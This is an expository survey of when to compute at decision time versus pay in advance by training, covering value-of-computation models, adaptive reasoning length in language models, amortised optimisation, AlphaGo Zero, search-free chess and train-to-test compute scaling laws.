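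Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a model in 2005 to explain why actions become habitual with training. A planning system searches a tree of possible outcomes, while a habit system stores a single value for each action, learned from past rewards. Each system estimates the uncertainty of its own values, and the system with the lower uncertainty controls the action. Early in training, that is the planning system, because it makes better use of limited experience. Later, the stored values become reliable while the search remains somewhat inaccurate, so the habit system takes over. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods can remain sensitive to a change in a food's value even after long training. The model attributes this to habits taking longer to become reliable in a more complicated task.

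That model compares the accuracy of the two systems but not their speed. Mehdi Keramati, Amir Dezfouli and Payam Piray added speed in 2011, using the value of computation. In their model, the animal plans only if

$$\text{VPI} > \bar{R}\,\tau,$$

where VPI is the expected gain from knowing an action's exact value, R̄ is the average reward per second, and τ is the time planning takes. Planning is therefore worthwhile when the stored values of the best actions are close together or uncertain, and less so when rewards are coming quickly. The model reproduces the effect of long training on rats. It also reproduces reaction times that shorten with practice and lengthen again when the rewards change. It does assume that planning gives perfectly accurate values, which makes planning look better than it is.

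People also plan more when planning brings larger rewards. In 2017 the psychologists Wouter Kool (not the route-finding researcher of the same name), Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman multiplied the rewards in some rounds of a game. Players planned more in those rounds if planning increased their earnings, but not in a version of the game where it made no difference. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) cites a related suggestion that animals "replay" the memories that would most improve their later choices. The effect of long training is harder to find in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training failed to make people's behaviour more habitual.

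Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths extended this reasoning to human thought. In *resource-rational analysis*, they look for the mental strategy that best balances expected benefit against the time and effort of thinking, among those a human brain can carry out. This is bounded optimality with the brain as the machine. They applied it to *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to a number they started from. If every adjustment takes effort, it makes sense to stop before reaching the best estimate. The theory predicts a larger bias under time pressure and a smaller one when mistakes matter more, and they found both effects in experiments.

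Critics object that a theorist who can choose the costs after seeing the behaviour can make almost anything look optimal. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison raised a similar objection to research on perception in 2018, and recommended building accurate models of how people decide without first asking whether the decisions are optimal. The objection is serious for explanations fitted to known results, but much less so for the anchoring experiments, where Lieder and Griffiths changed the costs and predicted the direction of the effect. *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) raises the separate difficulty that people may be able to change some of the limits on their own thinking. Those limits would then be part of what they optimise rather than fixed.

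### Language models that choose how long to reason

A language model that writes a chain of thought must decide at every token whether to keep reasoning or answer, and early reasoning models did this badly. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* that such models used about twenty times as many tokens as ordinary models to add 2 and 3, and one wrote out 13 solutions. When a model answered a mathematics problem correctly, its first solution was usually already right, and it spent the remaining tokens checking the answer or solving the problem again.

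One remedy is to train the model to decide whether to reason at all. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model for correct answers and adds a small bonus for answering directly, with a constraint meant to keep overall accuracy from falling. The bonus serves the same purpose as the 50p charge in the dispatcher's problem. On three sets of mathematics problems, this training shortened the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 53% on average and raised its accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

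Another remedy stops the reasoning from outside and needs no further training. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that detects points where the model seems about to change direction, often marked by the word "Wait". At these points it makes the model produce a trial answer, and it ends the reasoning if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. The first version of the paper reported reasoning chains that were 31–43% shorter, with slightly higher accuracy. The method depends on the model's confidence being well founded, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer will stop too soon.

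Commercial models now make similar decisions. In September 2025, OpenAI compared its coding model GPT-5-Codex with GPT-5 on requests from its own employees. The new model used 93.7% fewer tokens on the tenth of requests that needed the fewest, and spent about twice as long on the tenth that needed the most. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't measure whether the extra effort was worthwhile. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, uses clues in the request to decide how much to reason. Anthropic advised users to lower the model's effort setting if they found it was overthinking.

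*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of longer reasoning making answers worse. In one task, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, along with an irrelevant probability about the variety of the fruit, and must say how many fruits there are. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more the irrelevant details distracted them. OpenAI's reasoning models were less distracted, but were more easily misled when a question resembled a famous problem. When predicting students' grades, some models that reasoned for longer relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on weaker predictors such as sleep and stress. Giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

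Long chains of reasoning often accompany wrong answers because hard questions produce both. Gema and colleagues avoided this problem in part of their study by asking the same questions with different reasoning budgets. But they chose tasks that would expose the failure, so we can't tell from their results how common it is. It isn't universal, since longer chains did better in the network task.

Extra computation can never lower the expected quality of an ideal reasoner's decision, except through delay. Tuisov proves this by noting that the reasoner can always ignore the new result and keep its earlier choice. A language model has no such guarantee. Everything it writes becomes part of the text that determines its next tokens, so a misleading thought can displace a correct answer. A good stopping rule can therefore improve a language model's accuracy as well as save tokens.

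## Paying for optimisation in advance by training

A good stopping rule shortens each decision, but the computer still starts the next one from nothing, even when the new problem closely resembles earlier ones. A trained network avoids repeating this work because its parameters store what it learned from earlier problems. Training takes time and compute before the first decision, so the overall saving depends on how many decisions follow.

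### The break-even point

Let T be the cost of training, s the cost of one decision by search, and a the cost of one answer from the trained network. Searching for n decisions costs ns, while training the network and using it n times costs T + na. The network is therefore cheaper once

$$n > \frac{T}{s - a}.$$

Suppose a Go program uses 1,600 network evaluations per move when it searches, and one when it plays from the network alone. If training took the equivalent of 10<sup>12</sup> evaluations, playing without search saves that much compute after 10<sup>12</sup>/1,599, or about 6 × 10<sup>8</sup>, moves. At 100 moves per game, that is about six million games.

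This assumes that both methods choose equally good moves, which they rarely do. The route-planning network that Kool and colleagues trained would recover its nine hours of training time after 270,000 maps, compared with running Concorde at 0.12 seconds per map. But its routes are 0.34% longer than optimal, which adds 340 metres of driving to a 100-kilometre route and costs far more than 0.12 seconds of computing. If q is the average loss from the worse answer, in the same units as the other costs, the break-even point becomes T/(s − a − q). When q is larger than s − a, training never breaks even, however many routes the company plans.

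It is also fair to compare the network with a search weakened to the same playing strength. If that search needed only ten evaluations per move, the network would save nine per move instead of 1,599, and the Go program would have to play about 10<sup>11</sup> moves to save as much computation as its training used.

### Learning from solutions or from the objective

Amos describes two main ways to train a network g<sub>φ</sub> to predict solutions. *Regression* uses problems that someone has already solved, and reduces the average squared distance between the network's answer and the solution y\*:

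$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|g_\phi(x) - y^*(x)\big\|^2.$$

*Objective-based* training needs no solutions. It scores each answer with the objective itself and reduces the average score:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, f\big(g_\phi(x);\, x\big).$$

To reduce it, the computer uses backpropagation through both the objective and the network.

Regression can fail when a problem has several best answers. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar one metre to the left (y = −1) or one metre to the right (y = 1), and half the solved examples go each way. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is y = 0, which would steer the robot into the pillar. Objective-based training with f(y) = (y<sup>2</sup> − 1)<sup>2</sup> would move the prediction towards one side or the other.

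Regression also penalises errors of the same size equally. If the objective is 100y<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + y<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>, an error of 0.1 in y<sub>1</sub> raises the objective a hundred times as much as the same error in y<sub>2</sub>, but both give the same squared distance from the solution.

Objective-based training can get stuck in a local optimum, and it usually needs the gradient of the objective. Regression never has to evaluate the objective during training, which helps when each evaluation requires a long simulation. Amos considers regression best for turning known solutions into a faster model.

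Amos puts the speed-up from 8 seconds to 0.4 milliseconds at 25,000 times. The figures come from training a model of images, where the same kind of problem arises at every step. Over a million steps, direct optimisation would take about three months and the network less than seven minutes.

### The amortisation gap

The *amortisation gap* is the average loss from using the network's answer instead of the best one:

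$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(g_\phi(x);\, x) - f(y^*(x);\, x)\big].$$

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured how much is lost by using a trained network's output instead of optimising separately for each image. They studied models that describe each image with a short list of hidden numbers. Many values of these numbers could account for the same image, so the model needs a probability distribution over them. The network outputs the mean and spread of that distribution in one pass.

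Cremer and colleagues searched for the best mean and spread separately for each image. They checked for improvement every 100 steps and stopped only after ten checks in a row had found none, so every image took more than a thousand steps. This was so slow that they measured only 1,000 images from each of the two simpler collections and 100 from the third.

| Images | Gap from the simple shape of the distribution | Amortisation gap | Amortisation gap with a larger network |
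|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10, simplified) | 14.75 | 37.47 | not given |

The gaps are measured in *nats*, and a gap of one nat makes the estimated probability of an image too low by a factor of about 2.7. The approximation gap remains even after optimising for each image, because the model allows only distributions of a simple shape. On the photographs, the amortisation gap was more than twice as large as the approximation gap. A larger network reduced the amortisation gap but didn't remove it.

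These figures come from images the models had trained on, and new images can be harder. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an overly flexible network generalises worse, so a larger network doesn't necessarily give better answers to new problems.

A few steps of direct optimisation can narrow the gap. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes starting from the network's answer and refining it this way. Suppose the objective is (y − y\*)<sup>2</sup> and each gradient step halves the distance to y\*. If the network's answer is off by 0.1, five steps reduce the error to 0.003 and the gap in the objective about a thousandfold. Reaching a similar error from a starting error of 10 would take twelve steps. The saving is modest because this objective has only one minimum. When an objective has many, a good starting point can also determine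 which one the steps reach.

The developer can add the refinement after training, or include it in training so that the network learns to give answers that refine well. Amos cites a comparison in which including it worked better. But the computer must then differentiate through every refinement step, which requires extra memory and often second derivatives. Most such methods include only tens of steps, while solving the problem from scratch may take more than 100,000.

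Some recent work on language models instead avoids optimising at the moment of use. Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues report in *Amortized Latent Steering* that refining or checking an answer for each query can take 10 to 100 times the compute of ordinary generation. Their method compares the model's internal activations in successful and unsuccessful answers beforehand and stores the average difference as a single vector. During use, it adds a correction in that direction when the activations drift away from those typical of successful answers. On two sets of mathematics problems, the method ran two to five times as fast as iterative methods and was at least as accurate as a single chain of thought or a majority vote.

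### Expert iteration

Training on solutions requires someone to find them first. In *expert iteration*, search finds the solutions and the network it trains makes the next searches better. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced the method with four repeated steps:

1. The network plays against itself to produce positions.
2. In each position, a tree search looks for a better move than the network would choose.
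3. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices.
4. The new network guides the next round of searches.

They used Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They searched for moves with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many continuations from the current position. It returns more often to moves that have done well so far, then plays the move it has tried most.

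Anthony and colleagues first trained a network by imitation alone. They labelled 400,000 positions using a plain search with 10,000 simulations per move, and the network learned to predict the search's choices. With a single evaluation per move, the network then won 87 of 162 games against that search.

The network's playing strength depended on what it learned to predict. One version learned only the move that the search had chosen, while another learned what share of the simulations each move had received. After the first 100,000 positions, both failed to predict the search's move about 47% of the time, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger. (A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about 75%.) The shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training can concentrate on positions where a mistake matters.

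The choice of positions also matters, because a network that learns only from positions a strong player reaches gets no practice in the positions that follow its own mistakes. Anthony and colleagues therefore used the network's own play to choose three quarters of the 400,000 positions.

Adding the network to the search halved its speed, but the combination won 97% of games against the plain search with the same number of simulations. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%.

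Most of the running time went on searches that created training data. If search uses s compute per position and labels M positions, and this accounts for nearly all of the training compute T, then T is about Ms. If the network uses very little compute, a, per answer, the break-even point T/(s − a) is about M. The Hex network would save as much compute as its training used after roughly 400,000 moves, the number that search had labelled for it. The labelling also runs well in parallel, because the positions are separate problems.

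### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used a similar loop to train AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that started from random play (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). DeepMind (2017) described the program as its own teacher.

For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate v of who will win. Each simulation in the search repeatedly chooses the move with the largest value of

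$$Q + c_0\,\frac{P}{1 + N},$$

in simplified form, where Q is the average evaluation of the positions found after that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of earlier visits, and c<sub>0</sub> sets the balance. The search thus starts with moves the network favours, but relies more on its own findings as visits accumulate. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once.

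After 1,600 simulations, the visit counts give a new set of move probabilities π, usually much better than the network's original p. The program picks a move according to π and continues until the game ends with a result z. Training then reduces

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_i \pi_i \log p_i + c\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

The first term improves the prediction of the winner, and the second moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search. The third keeps the parameters θ small to limit overfitting. The program then uses the updated network to search in the next games.

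Search used nearly all the computation in AlphaGo Zero's first training run. The program played 4.9 million games in about three days. At roughly 200 moves per game, its searches took about 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> network evaluations. The gradient updates processed 1.4 billion positions, which comes to less than 0.3% of the total computation if each position counts as three evaluations.

A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 without search. If the Elo formula held over such a wide gap, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. The network alone was still rated close to AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which beat the European champion in 2015 using search on many processors.

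The Hex network caught up with its teacher because the teacher stayed the same. In AlphaGo Zero, every improvement to the network also improves the search it is trained to imitate. The bare network therefore can't replace the full program, and the break-even calculation with 1,600 evaluations per move doesn't apply. Training helps here mainly by making each simulation more useful.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same approach, still uses search to choose the moves in its training games. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) studies a more general form of the loop, in which a fast model learns the results of a slow procedure that uses the model itself. In its example, a minimax search (one that assumes the best reply at every turn) uses a linear model to evaluate final positions. The model is then trained to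 predict the search's result directly.

### Chess without search

How far imitation can replace search depends on the size of the network and the amount of data. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the chess program Stockfish 16 as the teacher. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in about 530 million positions from ten million online games. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would take a single processor about 8,864 days.

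A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. To play, it evaluates every legal move once and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. Its play can't be memorisation alone, since nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The ratings below come from a tournament between the programs.

| Program | Without search | With search |
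|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero (400 simulations) | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (400 simulations) | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | – | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | – | 2935 |

For AlphaZero and Leela, the middle column gives the rating of the network that evaluates positions. The comparison is rough because these programs had more information about earlier moves and were trained differently. The transformer was rated 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish, which spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, or about 1.5 seconds on a position with 30 moves. Stockfish plays 224 points better when it can divide the 1.5 seconds between the moves as it likes.

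On the chess site Lichess, the transformer earned a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

Playing on from a winning position mattered because the transformer sometimes failed to finish the game. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took, so the network could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among the top five moves when both programs rated all five as winning, so the system used some search in those positions.

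Dividing 8,864 days by the 1.5 seconds per position gives a break-even point of about 500 million moves, close to the number of positions Stockfish labelled. This leaves out the time spent training the transformer and the time it takes to play. By the 6N rule, training took about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and evaluating 30 moves takes about 10<sup>12</sup>. Ruoss and colleagues were asking whether a network could reproduce the results of search, and they call their models too slow to be practical. There is no break-even point on hardware where the transformer takes longer than Stockfish to choose a move.

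Later networks play better for their size. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes Leela's transformers, which Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge outperform their own with fewer operations because of chess-specific designs. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a newer Leela network, BT4, which plays at grandmaster level with one evaluation per move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) starts with a network rated 2374 against other engines and tries to improve it beyond imitating search, also with one evaluation per move.

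The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, on a scale that isn't comparable with the tournament above. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured one program with different amounts of search on the same scale. Its network alone reached 1,658, and 100,000 searches per move raised this to 3,251. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points, but took less than five seconds per move on a consumer graphics card.

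The same project trained a much smaller network to imitate the full one. With 100,000 searches per move, it scored 2,873, about 240 points below the full network with 10,000 searches per move. Ten times as much search did not make up for the smaller network's lower accuracy.

### Where trained answers fail

A network can give poor answers to problems unlike those it trained on. Chess960 has almost the same rules as ordinary chess, but the pieces on the back row start in one of 960 arrangements. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained falls from grandmaster strength in ordinary chess to nearer amateur level in Chess960. The learned route-finders that Ba and colleagues tested had the same weakness. A search program can still calculate ahead from an unfamiliar position, although any network it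 uses to evaluate positions may also be less accurate there.

Rare problems are hard to learn even when the training data includes them. If one problem in a million is of a certain kind, complete failure on it adds a millionth of its loss to the average, and a training set of ten million problems has about ten examples. Even a larger network may not learn much from so few. Direct optimisation does as much work on a rare problem as on a common one, so it may be worth keeping as a fallback where rare failures have serious consequences.

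An answer can also be hard to learn because it depends on a long calculation. In Go, a *ladder* is a sequence of forced moves that can run across the whole board, and a single distant stone can decide whether it ends in a capture. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training, after many other parts of the game.

Changing the objective causes a different kind of failure. A search for delivery routes can minimise fuel instead of distance once someone replaces the function it evaluates. A *fully amortised* network, in Amos's terms, doesn't use the objective after training, so it keeps producing short routes even if the company now wants to save fuel. Refining the network's answers under the new objective can correct them if the change is small, because the old answer is then a good starting point.

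If the developer expects certain changes, the network can take the changing values as input. A route network could receive the price of fuel and the driver's hourly wage along with the map, and learn how the best route depends on all three. This requires training on many combinations of prices and wages, and the network may still fail outside the range it was trained on. For other changes the developer must train it again, and each round of training saves compute only if the network then makes enough decisions. For example, a network might need to make 400,000 decisions to save as much compute as its training used. If the objective changes every 100,000 decisions and each retraining uses as much compute as the first, the network never saves compute overall.

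## Trading training compute against inference compute

The break-even calculation compared a network that never searches with a search that needs no training. Many strong systems, such as AlphaGo Zero, combine a trained network with search, so developers can reach the same performance with different mixtures of training and inference compute. The mixture that uses the least total compute depends on how much inference compute a given amount of extra training saves.

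### Hex on seven board sizes

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this with Hex, the connection game that Anthony and colleagues had used. Changing the board size makes Hex easier or harder without changing its rules. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 cells, using AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero's method. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training, and each played 1,024 matches against every other snapshot for the same board size.

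Elo ratings measure only differences between players, so Jones also needed a player of known strength. MoHex, an older program, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, and Jones set its rating to zero. The best networks matched MoHex over 128 games.

The *compute frontier* is the highest rating that any snapshot reached with a given amount of training compute. It starts flat at the level of random play, then rises steadily, and levels off at perfect play. For a board with n cells along each side and training compute T, Jones's fit to the rising part is

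$$\text{rating} \approx 510 \log_{10} T - 430\,n - 4400.$$

Ten times as much compute adds about 510 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's training compute is about 150 points stronger and wins roughly 70% of the games (Jones rounds this to two thirds). Adding a row and column to the board lowers the rating by 430 points, and offsetting that takes 10<sup>430/510</sup>, or about seven, times as much compute. The largest board is six such steps up from the smallest, so perfect play on it takes about 120,000 times as much compute. Even so, the fastest network for the 9 × 9 board needed only about three hours on one graphics card.

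The number of possible positions grows much faster than the training compute. Every cell is empty, black or white, so an n × n board has at most 3<sup>n²</sup> positions. Going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 multiplies this number by 3<sup>17</sup>, or about 130 million, while the training compute rises sevenfold. (Taking turns rules out nearly nine tenths of these positions on both boards, which hardly changes the comparison.) A network can play well in positions it has never met, so it doesn't need training on each one. But the matches don't prove that it plays perfectly everywhere. A proof would have to cover every reply by the opponent, as the proofs for checkers and Othello do.

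Fits to the smaller boards also predicted the frontiers on larger ones, and the error shrank rapidly as Jones added more small boards. If the pattern continues, a researcher could estimate how much compute a large problem will need before attempting it.

The rate differs in other games. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players also rotate parts of the board. Ten times as much compute added only about 220 Elo points in each. They don't know why the rate in Hex was more than twice as high, but suggest that the type of game or the shape of the networks may explain it. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) reported that in two further games, checkers and Oware, networks past a certain size played worse as they grew. They became better at judging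 late positions but worse at judging early ones, which matter more.

### How much search a better network saves

In the matches so far, each player examined 64 positions per move. Jones then varied this number from 1 to 512 with the networks for the 9 × 9 board. Each tenfold increase in training compute let the program reach the same rating with about one fifteenth of the inference compute.

Jones had expected the same improvement in play to take much less inference compute than training compute, and was surprised that the factors were so similar. Jones's explanation is that a search needs to find a good move only in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position.

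Training for ten times as long adds far more operations than a fifteenfold cut in search saves on each move. Suppose training took 10<sup>16</sup> operations and each evaluation of the network takes 500,000, about what Jones reports for a network that reached perfect play. Training for ten times as long would add 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations. Cutting a search of 64 evaluations fifteenfold would save about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> operations per move, so the extra training would reduce total compute only after about three billion moves.

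The exchange rate also depends on how well the program already plays. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) repeated and extended the Hex experiments and found that ten times the training replaced about forty times the search among weak players. Near perfect play, forty times the training replaced only about thirteen times the search. Larger networks alone couldn't reach perfect play, so search became harder to replace. At perfect play the trade-off disappeared, and a single combination used both the least training and the least search.

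### Dividing a compute budget

If the exchange rate is roughly constant, it determines how to divide a budget. Suppose that performance is

$$P = a \log T + b \log I,$$

where T is training compute and I is inference compute per query. With n queries, the total cost is T + nI. Spending 1% more on training raises P by about 0.01a and costs 0.01T. Spending 1% more on every query raises P by about 0.01b and costs 0.01nI. At the best division, both have to give the same improvement per operation, so a/T = b/(nI), and therefore

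$$\frac{nI}{T} = \frac{b}{a}.$$

The left side is the ratio of total inference compute to training compute, and the right side doesn't depend on the number of queries. In Jones's experiments, multiplying training compute by ten had the same effect as multiplying inference compute by fifteen, so a log 10 = b log 15 and b/a ≈ 0.85. A developer should therefore use 54% of the compute budget for training and 46% for inference, whether the program will play a thousand moves or a billion.

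As the number of queries n grows, keeping P constant with the least total compute requires training compute T to grow in proportion to n<sup>b/(a+b)</sup>, or about n<sup>0.46</sup> at Jones's rate. If the program has to play a hundred times as many moves, its developer should therefore use 8.3 times as much compute for training. Each move then needs only 8.3% of the compute it did before, and total compute rises 8.3 times instead of a hundred times.

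Ege Erdil made the same argument about language models in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024), to explain why OpenAI seemed to spend similar amounts on training and inference. In his example, a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If using ten times as much compute for training lets the company use a tenth as much for inference, it can get the same performance with 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101.

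Erdil also asked how much the answer depends on the rate at which training compute can replace inference compute. If a tenfold increase in training replaces a hundredfold increase in inference, the company should use two thirds of its compute for training. Training should get ten times as much compute as inference only if that tenfold increase replaces a 10<sup>10</sup>-fold increase in inference, and inference should get ten times as much as training only if it replaces an increase of about 1.26 times. Researchers have measured rates much closer to parity, where a tenfold increase in one replaces a tenfold increase in the other.

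| What the developer trades | Extra training | Inference it replaces | Best ratio of inference to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in Hex (Jones) | 10× | 15× | 0.85 |
| Search in Hex, weak play | 10× | 40× | 0.6 |
| Search in Hex, near-perfect play | 40× | 13× | 1.5 |
| Model size, by training on more data | 16× | 5× | 1.7 |
| Repeated attempts, costly to check | 10× | 28× | 0.7 |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 0.5 |

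Every row except the first comes from Villalobos and Atkinson. The last three rows give averages over a wide range, and the rate varies within it. Their ranges end where the increase in one type of compute is six times the saving in the other, measured on a logarithmic scale. At those ends, the best ratio of training to inference compute would be six or one sixth.

The rule requires the exchange rate to hold only near the developer's current allocation. It fails when more training can no longer reduce inference compute. In Hex, for example, the program needs at least one evaluation per move. After training with 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the developer would allot 8.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> to inference under the rule, enough for 17 billion evaluations. If the program has to play more moves than that, inference will take a larger share even without any search. Epoch AI thinks this is the most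 likely way for the conclusion to be wrong, because a company may have used every known method of reducing inference compute and still use most of its compute for inference.

The rule also assumes that all queries are equally important and that the developer knows n before training, which is rarely true. Once a model exists, its training compute has already been spent, and someone with one valuable question can spend far more on the answer than the average user. For multi-step reasoning tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute could match the performance of a model with about 100 times the training compute. They concluded that companies might have considerably more capable versions of their models for a few uses than they could afford to offer to everyone.

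### Why developers train small models for longer

A language model that answers directly does no search that could be shortened, but a smaller model needs less compute per token. By the 6N and 2N rules, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and serving M tokens takes 2NM. The two are equal when M = 3D, whatever the size of the model.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how to get the lowest error from a fixed amount of training compute. They fitted the formula

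$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where L is the prediction error and E is the part that no model can remove. They concluded that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. This is the origin of the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which is often called *Chinchilla* scaling after the model they trained to test it. Their calculation left out inference. In 2023 Nikhil Sardana and colleagues included the expected number of served tokens, and the best model became smaller, with more training data.

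Suppose both exponents are one third, which is close to the published fits. The two error terms are then equal at the training-only optimum. Halving the number of parameters raises the first term by 26%, so the second has to fall by 26% to keep the loss the same, which takes 2.5 times as much data. Training compute rises by only 23%, because each token takes half as many operations. In the table, D is the number of training tokens for the original model, and one unit of compute is the amount used to train it.

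| Model size | Training data | Training compute | Total after serving 3D tokens | Total after serving 30D tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | D | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Half | 2.5D | 1.2 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| A quarter | 14D | 3.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| An eighth | no amount is enough | – | – | – |

After about 1.4D served tokens, the half-size model has used less total compute than the original. With much more use, the quarter-size model's total is slightly lower still. At an eighth of the size, the first error term alone is as large as both terms were originally, so even unlimited data can't make up for the missing parameters.

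Training a model on more data than would be optimal if only training compute counted is called *overtraining*, although it doesn't make the model worse. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that Meta trained Llama-2-7B on about 290 tokens per parameter and Google trained Gemma 2-9B on about 890. They describe these figures as multiples of the recommended ratio, but the multiples are about 14 and 44. *Distillation*, which Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* describes as fine-tuning a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one, also uses more compute in training to save compute at inference.

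### Repeated sampling

The saving from a small model can also pay for extra attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.05 of being correct, pass@k for k = 32 is 81%. But a person or an automated verifier still has to pick out a correct answer. Choosing one of the 32 at random succeeds 5% of the time, the same as a single attempt.

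An imperfect verifier limits the gain from extra attempts. Suppose 5% of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 32 attempts, it accepts an average of 1.6 right answers and about 1.5 wrong ones. A program that returns the first accepted answer will be right about 49% of the time. More attempts would raise this to 51% at most, because only about 51% of accepted answers are right.

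Pass@k also depends on how p varies between problems. If half the problems have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0, the average is again 0.05, but 32 attempts solve only 48% of all the problems. Putting the average p into the formula overestimates this as 81%.

A perfect verifier is realistic for some tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests or a formal proof that a computer can check. Villalobos and Atkinson found that a million times as much inference compute could replace a thousand times as much training compute, but only in such tasks.

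In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that a smaller language model with more inference compute could outperform a larger one. They compared existing models, but a developer who knows beforehand that users will draw many samples may do better to train a different model.

### Train-to-Test scaling laws

Roberts and colleagues looked for the best model to train for repeated sampling. They fixed a training budget and an inference budget per token, and then chose the model size N, the training data D and the number of samples k together:

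$$6ND \leq C_{\text{train}}, \qquad 2Nk \leq C_{\text{inf}}.$$

The laws treat the training and inference budgets as separate, so they give the best model for each pair of budgets but not the best way to divide a single total between the two.

Their first law adds a term for the number of samples to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}, \qquad k = \frac{C_{\text{inf}}}{2N}.$$

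Here L is the average of −log(pass@k), which is zero if the samples always include a right answer. A larger N lowers the first error term, but it leaves less data within the training budget and fewer samples within the inference budget. The best model is therefore smaller than it would be if k were always one.

The second law predicts pass@k directly. It takes account of differences in difficulty by letting p vary between questions according to a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The mean and spread of this distribution depend on the error that the Chinchilla formula predicts for N and D. Averaging over it gives

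$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{B}(u,\, v + k)}{\mathrm{B}(u, v)},$$

where B is the Beta function and u and v are the parameters of the distribution.

Roberts and colleagues fitted both laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. An earlier study of Chinchilla scaling supplied 85 of them. The team trained the other 21 because the existing models did not reach the region where the laws predicted the optimum. They tested the models on eight tasks, four from existing tests and four made up of short questions written by other language models. For each question, they measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct answer.

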